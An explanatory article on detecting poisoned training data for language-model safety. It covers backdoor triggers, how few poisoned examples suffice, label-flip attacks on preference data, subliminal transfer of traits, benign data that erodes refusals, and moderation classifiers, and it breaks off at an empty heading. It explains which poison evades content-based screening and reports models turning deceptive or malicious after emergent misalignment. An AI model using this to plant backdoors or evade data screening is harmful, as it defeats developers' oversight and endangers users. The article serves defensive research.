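# Automated detection of poisoned training data for AI safety

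## What is poisoned training data, and how is a detector of it scored?

Poisoned training data are examples that an attacker has added to or altered in a dataset so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Security researchers were poisoning spam filters and image classifiers in the laboratory years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Large language models have made the problem bigger because they learn from far more text than any team can read, and strangers wrote most of it. Developers therefore look to automated detectors, which are programs that search the training data or the trained model for signs of poisoning.

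### Where outsiders can insert data

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the public web. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller dataset, typically instructions paired with good answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows requests and declines harmful ones. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains the assistant toward the preferred answers, either directly on the pairs or through a separate model that has learned to score answers. "Post-training" refers to everything after pre-training.

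Pre-training is the most exposed stage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text. Anyone who later acquires one of those addresses controls what the next downloader receives from it. Publishers can release a cryptographic fingerprint of each page so that downloaders can check that nothing has changed, but no such check exists for text that was hostile from the start.

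Attackers can also plant poison in comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments in the archived copies, without posting anything on live sites. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the usual filters for length, language and quality let through 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplied together, these three rates give a chance of about 0.13% that a planted comment ends up in a training corpus. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. The filters showed little sensitivity to the poison itself, since quality filters screen for bad writing and a planted comment can be well written. Pages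 with their original comments passed at 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

Fine-tuning and preference datasets are much smaller, and developers curate them. But Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately gather instruction and feedback data from many people, any of whom could submit poisoned examples.

Attackers can also compromise a model without poisoning its training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) separates data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data using its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds direct tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who downloads a tampered model may have no poisoned examples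 for a detector to find.

### Backdoors, triggers and safety data

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has planted or altered. Many attackers use such examples to install a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. Without it the model behaves normally, so a developer finds nothing wrong in routine tests. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model shows the planted behaviour.

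Some poison has no trigger. For instance, Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one of two rival companies, and the preference applied whenever a model had to choose between them.

Safety data is training data used to teach or test how a model handles harm. One common form pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Another is a preference comparison in which the prompt is risky and the annotator has marked the more responsible answer as better. Safety data also includes jailbreak samples, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Developers collect these to train models to resist them. All of this material contains harmful language for legitimate reasons, so its content overlaps with that of the poisoned data a detector is supposed to find.

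### How few poisoned examples are enough

Researchers long measured poison as a share of the training data. On that view, larger corpora are harder to poison. If an attacker needs to control 0.1% of a corpus, a large enough corpus would require more poisoned text than anyone could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set for each size had about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted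 documents into each training set and ran every combination three times. The planted documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The team measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of 50 means visibly damaged output. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%, so the backdoor still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

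UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that such attacks could be more feasible than people had believed. In its own account of the study, Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models well above 13 billion parameters.

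In an experiment closer to safety data, the same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger and compliant answers. The last two kinds always appeared in equal numbers. The team varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in whether the attack worked. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger and all of those with no trigger, so a developer who tested it on ordinary harmful requests would have judged it safe.

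Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to a parallel experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, in which the planted behaviour was a switch into German. With *n* training examples in total and *β* poisoned ones, the attack success rate was roughly

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

The total *n* has very little influence in this formula. A dataset 100 times larger (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) would need only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well. The required number also varied with the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. Depending on that rate, it took from 20 to 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%.

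The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call software tools, covers 161 fine-tuning runs on that model and counts a backdoor as installed when it works at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that mark, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but it showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. The threshold was far higher than in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, so there is no universal number of poisoned examples below which a dataset is safe.

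Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pre-training survives post-training. In their small trials, a modest amount of corrective fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown a backdoor surviving a full and clean post-training process. Its effect grew with model size and fell sharply at lower poison rates. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size for the brand preferences they studied. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model retained under 15%. The two studies differ too much in behaviours and training recipes to say which trend is more typical.

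### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) found poisoned examples that had almost no effect alone but a strong effect once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. This complicates the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters, because adding clean data should then do nothing or, at most, dilute the poison a little.

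Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that does not mention the trait. The researchers instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for prompts that included the name Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none. A copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training time does not explain the change, because a copy trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still answered in English.

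The effect also appeared in three settings without subliminal learning. In the first, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names, and the trait was tending to answer general questions like a person of the 19th century. In the second, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed a grading rule, and the trait was giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The trigger was a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model). In the third, a small classifier of handwritten digits was trained to misread digits with a white patch in the corner.

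| Planted behaviour, with the trigger present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misread digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment figure is the smallest of the four and the closest to a real safety problem. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same system prompt, so the poison alone had barely changed the rate. The mixture that produced a rate of 15.7% produced 4.5% under an ordinary system prompt.

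Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together. The model cannot tell which of them goes with the trait, and training favours the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input than a single name. Clean examples show the same task without the trait. That leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their simplified statistical model, the fraction *L* of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger is

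*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with *a* much smaller than *c*. With the researchers' illustrative constants (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3% however much the developer adds.

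The experiments mostly follow this pattern. General instruction data could not replace the clean number lists, although it did produce a weaker version of the misalignment effect. A minimum number of poisoned lists was still needed. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, while 500 raised the rate of German answers to 18.0%. Too much clean data also weakened the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the best results in two runs were 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. When the researchers held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers was zero at both extremes and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A repeat gave a lower peak at a slightly different share, so the exact figures are uncertain.

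These results come from two small open language models and one digit classifier, with poison that the researchers built themselves, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pre-training. The finding that a small absolute number of examples can be enough still stands, but the count alone cannot predict the outcome, because the poisoned share, the size of the dataset and the kind of clean data around the poison also matter. A developer screening data could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, find nothing, and then create the backdoor by merging the batch with clean data.

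### What a detector judges, and how researchers score it

Many detectors judge one example at a time, scoring how suspicious a prompt and its answer look together. The developer then removes every example that scores above a chosen cut-off. This is the most convenient kind of result, since the developer knows exactly what to delete. It is also the most vulnerable to the problem that Clarke and colleagues describe, because a list of numbers contains no German for the detector to find.

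Other detectors classify a whole dataset as poisoned or clean. This helps a company decide whether to accept data from a supplier, but it doesn't identify the poisoned examples. A detector can also check the trained model for signs of a backdoor, in some cases without access to the training data, but by then the developer has already paid for the training. Scores from these settings are not interchangeable, because a detector that flags 90% of poisoned datasets may have detected only a few of the poisoned examples in each.

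The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Researchers can measure both directly in a laboratory test, and neither depends on how common poisoned items are. Precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, does depend on this. Reviewers can use it to estimate how many of the flagged items are worth reading.

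Many papers report AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUC and still be poor. Suppose 5% of clean examples score above every poisoned one and the other 95% score below every poisoned one. The AUC is then 0.95, but the developer cannot catch a single poisoned example without also flagging 5% of the clean data, or about 50,000 examples in every million.

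Published scores also depend on what information the detector is given in advance. An informed detector, which papers call an oracle, is given a description of how the poison was made and what it is meant to achieve. Developers don't have that description in practice, so an informed detector's score is closer to an upper limit than to what they should expect.

Rarity is the main reason why good laboratory scores turn into poor results on real datasets. Take a dataset of 1,000,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones among them, and a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 of the poisoned examples. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean ones, which is about 10,000. Precision is therefore 225 out of roughly 10,200, or about 2%. A reviewer would read some 44 innocent examples for every poisoned one. The same detector looks quite different when the same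 250 poisoned examples sit in a smaller dataset:

| Size of dataset | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 225 | about 100 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 225 | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 225 | about 10,000 | 2% |

To reach 50% precision in the largest dataset, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%, or one mistake in every 4,400 clean examples. Pre-training corpora are several orders of magnitude larger. Vassilev and colleagues write that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult," and the need for such a low false positive rate is a good part of the reason.

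Counting flags to judge the dataset as a whole does not solve the problem. A million clean examples would produce about 10,000 flags, give or take 100 by chance, and the poison adds a little over 220. The developer could attribute that excess to poison only if they knew the false positive rate almost exactly, because a rise from 1.00% to 1.02%, which a slightly different mix of topics could easily cause, would add about 200 flags with no poison present.

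Low precision matters less if the developer deletes everything the detector flags. Here, that removes about 1% of the clean data and leaves 25 poisoned examples, well below the 100 that failed in the pre-training runs of Souly and colleagues. Even a detection rate of 60% might then be enough. That margin is unreliable, though, because 20 poisoned examples were sufficient in one of their fine-tuning settings and an attacker can plant more than 250. The clean data lost is also unlikely to be a random 1%. If a detector reacts to harmful content, many of the clean examples it wrongly flags will be refusals and jailbreak samples, which teach the model to be safe.

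## Why is data about safety violations harder to screen than other data?

Safety data routinely contains text such as instructions for building a weapon, so developers can't treat that text as a warning sign, as they could in a collection of recipes. The correct label often depends on the developer's policy, so a planted label can look like an ordinary disagreement between annotators. Some harmless-looking examples are harmful to train on. Developers also have very few confirmed samples of real poisoned data on which to train or test a detector.

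### Harmful text is normal in safety data

Consider three training records built around the same harmful question:

| Question | Response | What the record is |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | Refusal | Ordinary refusal training |
| Harmful question | Harmful answer | An error or poison in fine-tuning data, but legitimate as the rejected half of a preference comparison |
| Harmful question with a trigger | Harmful answer | Poison that installs a backdoor |

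A filter that reads only the questions can't separate poisoned records from legitimate safety data, because the questions are the same in both apart from the trigger. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records has 2,000 that pair a harmful question with a refusal, 100 poisoned ones that pair a harmful question containing a trigger with a harmful answer, and 7,900 about ordinary topics. Even if the filter flags 90% of the harmful questions and none of the ordinary ones, it flags 1,800 legitimate records and 90 poisoned ones, so its precision is 4.8%.

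A higher detection rate would not improve that figure. Poisoned records make up 100 of the 2,100 harmful questions, which is also 4.8%, so the filter does no better than picking harmful questions at random. If the developer deletes everything it flags, 200 refusals and 10 poisoned records remain. Ten may be too few for a backdoor, judging by the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, but the developer has also deleted 90% of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

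A filter can read the response as well as the question. Suppose a second filter does this, flagging 90% of harmful answers and mistaking 2% of refusals for harmful answers, perhaps because some refusals repeat parts of the request. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned records and 40 of the 2,000 legitimate ones. Precision rises to 69%, and 98% of the refusal training data is kept. These rates are only illustrative, but reading the response largely solves the problem for plain pairs of questions and refusals, so a developer has no good reason to screen the questions alone.

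Reading the response to check for harm works less well for other kinds of safety data. A preference comparison contains a good answer and a bad one by design, so a harmful answer in the record is not evidence of poisoning. The same is true of training data for a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as safe or harmful and needs many harmful samples to learn from. Reading the response also fails when the poison is a refusal. An attacker might want a model to refuse harmless questions about a particular subject, and each planted refusal would look like careful safety training.

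### The correct label depends on the policy

A filter that reads responses also needs a rule for what counts as a bad one, and public datasets do not share a rule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge every response in two widely used collections of preference comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The model applied a single policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Under this policy, 82.2% of the responses marked as better in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, and 87.2% of those marked as worse in HH-RLHF were safe.

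Neither figure indicates poisoning. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response is only the safer of the two, and often both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, according to Kumar and colleagues, the rejected response is often the less helpful one, regardless of safety. A detector that required the preferred response to be safe would flag about 35,700 of the 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons they examined, and a handful of planted ones would be hard to find among them.

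*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that only 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are wrong, compared with 38.97% in HH-RLHF. The 1.44% is compatible with the 82.2% found by Kumar and colleagues, because a label can correctly prefer the less harmful answer even when both answers are harmful. But a developer who wants to know how much of PKU-SafeRLHF looks suspicious could reasonably arrive at either 1% or 82%, depending on which question they ask.

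Annotators also disagree with each other and with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines annotator consistency in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because honest labels are this unstable, a label that contradicts the majority is weak evidence of an attack.

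Sending doubtful comparisons back to people is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many confidently defended, in writing, a response they had just rejected.

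The participants also agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Suppose a developer uses similar people to recheck 10,000 comparisons, 100 of which an attacker has swapped. They would dispute about 56 of the swapped labels and more than 4,300 of the untouched ones. Their precision would be about 1.3%, compared with 1% for picking comparisons at random. Expert annotators with a written policy should do better, but they cost more, and the policy would still need to specify how to label borderline cases.

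Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Some of the low rates depended on the model seeing its earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had stated only its choice, without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### When the poison is one swapped choice

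This uncertainty about labels matters most in preference data, where an attacker can poison a record without writing any text, by swapping which of two answers is marked as better. This leaves a false label on legitimate text. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that such attacks are practical partly because the attacker does not have to add many new comparisons.

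Randomly swapping preference labels does limited damage. Wu trained reward models, which learn to score answers, on HH-RLHF with varying shares of the labels swapped. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved only when between a sixth and a third of all labels were wrong. But the swaps were hard to detect with the usual quality check, the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

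Swapping selected labels does more damage than swapping labels at random. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from small versions of Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024. The smaller model scored 92.3 on a safety benchmark when trained on clean data, and 92.8 when a random 5% of the labels were swapped. When the 5% were instead selected for their importance to safety, the score fell to 71.8. Swapping only 0.5% selected this way, or roughly 500 comparisons, lowered it to 83.1. Neither selective swap lowered the score for ordinary conversation, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed the damage.

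Large labelling errors have gone unnoticed even when no attacker caused them. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another popular preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

Researchers have tried several ways to find swapped labels automatically. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of trusted comparisons. They train a reward model on the full dataset and estimate, for each training comparison, whether giving it more weight would increase the model's error on the trusted set. They suspect swapped labels in the comparisons that would increase the error most. In their test, the swapped labels imitated human annotators' biases toward long answers and flattery.

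A second approach needs no trusted set. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, watch the model while it trains directly on the comparisons. For each one they compute a margin:

*m* = *β* × [log(*P*(better) / *P*₀(better)) − log(*P*(worse) / *P*₀(worse))]

*P* is the probability the model in training gives an answer, *P*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy saved before this training began, and *β* sets the scale. "Better" and "worse" refer to the labels in the dataset, which may be false. A positive margin means that training has moved the model toward the answer labelled as better. If the margin is far below those of other comparisons, the rest of the data is training the model to prefer the other answer, and the labels may have been swapped. Cho and colleagues then partly reverse the label during training instead of deleting the comparison. If the margin is close to average, they treat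 the comparison as a possible tie and reduce its influence. In stress tests with injected swaps and ties, the method could tell the two apart.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that gives each comparison a weight and flags those whose weight drops below 1. Its test used simulated data and varied how obvious the swaps were, from fairly close comparisons to very clear ones.

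| Method and type of swap | Data | Labels swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, favouring long answers | Helpfulness comparisons | 6.56% | AUC 0.80 |
| Min and colleagues, favouring flattery | Helpfulness comparisons | 4.17% | AUC 0.711 |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, least to most obvious swaps | Simulated comparisons | 5% or 10% | Detection rate 70% to 98%, false positive rate 1.2% to 0.5% |

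The first two results are well above chance but too weak for a developer to delete flagged comparisons without checking them. The simulated results are much better, with a precision of 83% to 94%, but that precision depends on swaps being common. If an attacker swapped 250 labels out of 100,000, a detector with the best rates in the table would flag 245 of the swapped labels and about 500 correct ones, for a precision of 33%.

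None of these tests used safety comparisons. Scores may be lower there, because detection was best when the swaps were obvious, and the labels in safety data are often close calls. Errors on close calls also did the most harm in Wu's experiments. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences if the swaps fell on the closest comparisons, and 23% if they fell on the clearest.

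The approach of Cho and colleagues may also be vulnerable to a deliberate attack because it relies on the rest of the data to teach the model which responses to prefer. A group of poisoned comparisons that share a trigger could teach the model the attacker's rule, and their margins would then look normal. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* addresses strategic swaps of this sort and proposes removing or down-weighting the comparisons that most affect training. This limits the damage but does not establish which labels are false.

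Acting on a detector's flags can also make a model worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama 3 8B on the results. Some methods had six public reward models vote on each label. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, removing the comparisons whose labels most of the reward models disagreed with raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, but reversing those labels instead lowered it to 3.2. On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels that most of the reward models disagreed with raised the score from 6.0 to 7.0.

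The labelling rules might explain part of this difference. If the committee tends to pick the more helpful answer and the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF mark the less harmful one as better, reversing a label could reward the more harmful answer. But removing only the comparisons whose labels conflicted with all six models also reduced the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 3.3, and the labelling rules do not obviously account for that. A developer would have to test a cleaning method on their own data before relying on it.

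Checking whether each label is correct would not catch every poisoned comparison, because some poisoned comparisons are labelled correctly. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoned pairs of images, used to train image generators, in which the picture marked as better did look better. Human annotators independently chose that picture in 91.67% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as odd. Six statistical detectors each caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, and at most 23.8% at a rate of 5%. The best detector had an AUC of 0.808, which would look respectable without these detection rates. These results are for images and may not carry over to text.

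### Harmless to read, harmful to train on

Some training data weakens a model's safeguards even though it contains no harmful text or wrong labels. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes early experiments on two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Researchers fine-tuned them on examples that were not explicitly harmful and that content moderation tools did not flag. Between 10 and 100 of these examples were enough to make the models comply with a broad range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular instruction datasets, which nobody had designed to do harm, also weakened refusals, but less.

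Newer models can still have this problem. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions. The strength of the attacks varied greatly from model to model, so the older figures are a poor guide to current models.

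One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, as shown in earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues. If a model's refusals depend mainly on how it begins its answers, fine-tuning on thousands of examples that begin helpfully could undo them, whatever the examples are about. Some examples do more damage than others, however. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that researchers have used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples that did far more harm than random ones.

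Some benign data erodes refusals by accident. It isn't poison, because no attacker planted it, but it makes poison harder to identify. A detector that checks content will miss both, while one that checks effects may flag both without showing whether anyone intended the harm. Intent may not matter to a developer who only wants a safe model, but it does to one deciding whether to stop using a data supplier.

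Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data, is a more surprising case. According to Reddy and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained insecure code that the requests had not asked for. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed hostile preferences, although none of the examples contained general harmful content of this kind.

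Two control experiments help explain the result. Models did not become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a benign educational reason. The misalignment therefore depended on the answer containing a flaw the user had not asked for. Reddy and colleagues also describe later research that points to a general "misaligned persona" inside the models. On that account, a model becomes misaligned in general more easily than it learns the narrow habit of writing bad code for unsuspecting users.

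A scanner that looks for security flaws could find the insecure code, but it would also flag the educational examples, which did not cause the same harm. A moderation classifier that looks for violence, hate or deception would find none in a programming dataset. A developer who screened only the data labelled as safety-related would never examine the insecure code, although it changes how the model handles safety.

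A programmer can see the flaw in insecure code, but subliminal learning may leave nothing visible in the data, as with the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' German-answering experiment. The usual explanation is that the model that wrote the lists and the copy trained on them start from the same weights. Training the copy to imitate the first model on any task moves its weights toward the first model's, which also transfers other traits. If this is right, the numbers contain no hidden message about the trait that a clever enough reader could decode.

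If this explanation is right, an attacker would need to generate the text with the developer's own base model or a close relative of it. That would be hard if the model is secret, but not if it is one of the open models that many companies fine-tune. Developers could also create the problem themselves by training a new model on text from an earlier version that had picked up an unwanted trait.

### Few confirmed samples to learn from

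A spam filter can learn from millions of messages that users have reported. Developers have no comparable collection of poisoned safety data, because attackers don't disclose which examples they changed. A swapped preference also looks the same whether an attacker or a tired annotator produced it. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 comparisons in the original HH-RLHF data that their method ranked most suspicious. Of these, 47 were mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The method found errors, but nothing in the records could show that an error was deliberate.

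Researchers therefore make their own poisoned data, as they did for every result in the table of swapped preferences. A detector may then learn to recognise how the test was built. Duan and colleagues suspect this happened with their best result, an AUC of 0.808. A single image generator made the poisoned pictures, while the clean ones came from 18 different generators, so the AUC may partly measure a difference between generators.

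Some detectors avoid the shortage of poisoned samples because they need only clean ones. But trusted clean data is also scarce, and it has to resemble the data under test. Min and colleagues needed as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but when they took these from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620. Wu found that statistical tests could reveal swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, but the tests required either training several models or comparing with a reference known to be clean, and developers do not normally have either.

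Confirmed poisoned samples are scarce for all kinds of data, so this scarcity explains less of the difference between safety data and other data than the overlap in content or the dependence on policy. It probably hinders the screening of safety data more, though, because developers have fewer other ways to check that data. They can run a suspicious piece of code or check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but they have no comparable test for whether a refusal was appropriate or which of two cautious answers is better.

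Collecting attacks from real users would help with the shortage, but it gives attackers another way to poison training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed this for the jailbreak samples that developers gather to update their safety classifiers.

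## What do moderation classifiers and language-model reviewers catch?

A developer who cannot read a whole dataset can have another model read it. Moderation classifiers check each example against a list of known harms. Language-model reviewers are general models that a developer prompts to look for anything suspicious, so they could in principle find poison that no list covers. In tests, both have caught most of the poison with visible signs, such as openly harmful answers or a strange trigger word, but have missed most of the poison that reads like ordinary data.

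### How a moderation classifier scores one example

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early moderation classifier with a published design. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built it by fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters, so it classifies text by answering a written question. The question has four parts:

1. a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers
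2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
3. the conversation itself
4. the format for the answer

The first token of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates. The score comes from the probability the model assigns to that first token. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.83, a developer with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the example, and one with a cut-off of 0.9 would keep it.

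Inan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. A moderation classifier should label the user's message "safe" and the assistant's reply "unsafe", with criminal planning as the category. A developer screening training data would mostly want the label for the reply.

To train Llama Guard, its developers took harmful and harmless prompts from an Anthropic dataset, generated a mix of cooperative and refusing responses, and had experts label both. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training. The training data therefore includes many refusals of harmful requests, and the classifier should be able to tell them from harmful answers.

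For some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the list of categories and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the categories it is given, which is useful to companies with their own policies, but by design it also treats anything outside the list as safe. The original list covered violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Insecure code, a planted preference for one company and needless refusals fall outside these categories. A developer can add a category, but must first work out what the poison does.

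The list can also cause false alarms in data written under a different policy. Under the self-harm category, even a supportive response is a violation unless it points to health resources. If a clean dataset of sympathetic replies doesn't mention these resources, almost every reply could be flagged.

Meta has since updated the classifier, and the third version is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes existing classifiers as typically turning a text into a single safety label, and proposes also using the probabilities of the model that is writing the text. This suits live monitoring better than data screening, because a training example from an outside supplier usually arrives as text alone.

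### Screening by fine-tuning services

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models already screen training data for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure for GPT-4o and other older OpenAI models on its cloud service. Before training, the service checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many responses are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

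Fixed thresholds are a problem for people who work with safety data. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the service had rejected a file with 70 hits for violence. Ayala's organisation needed the flagged examples to build a classifier. It had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but not the training check.

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message saying their file was rejected because it either contained "too many examples" that violated OpenAI's policies or was meant to make the model produce outputs that would. The customer said the data was clean and that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of it, even at a very low threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this account. If the first reason is accurate as worded, the service accepts files with some violations,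 and an attacker may need only a small number of poisoned examples.

### What Llama Guard caught and missed

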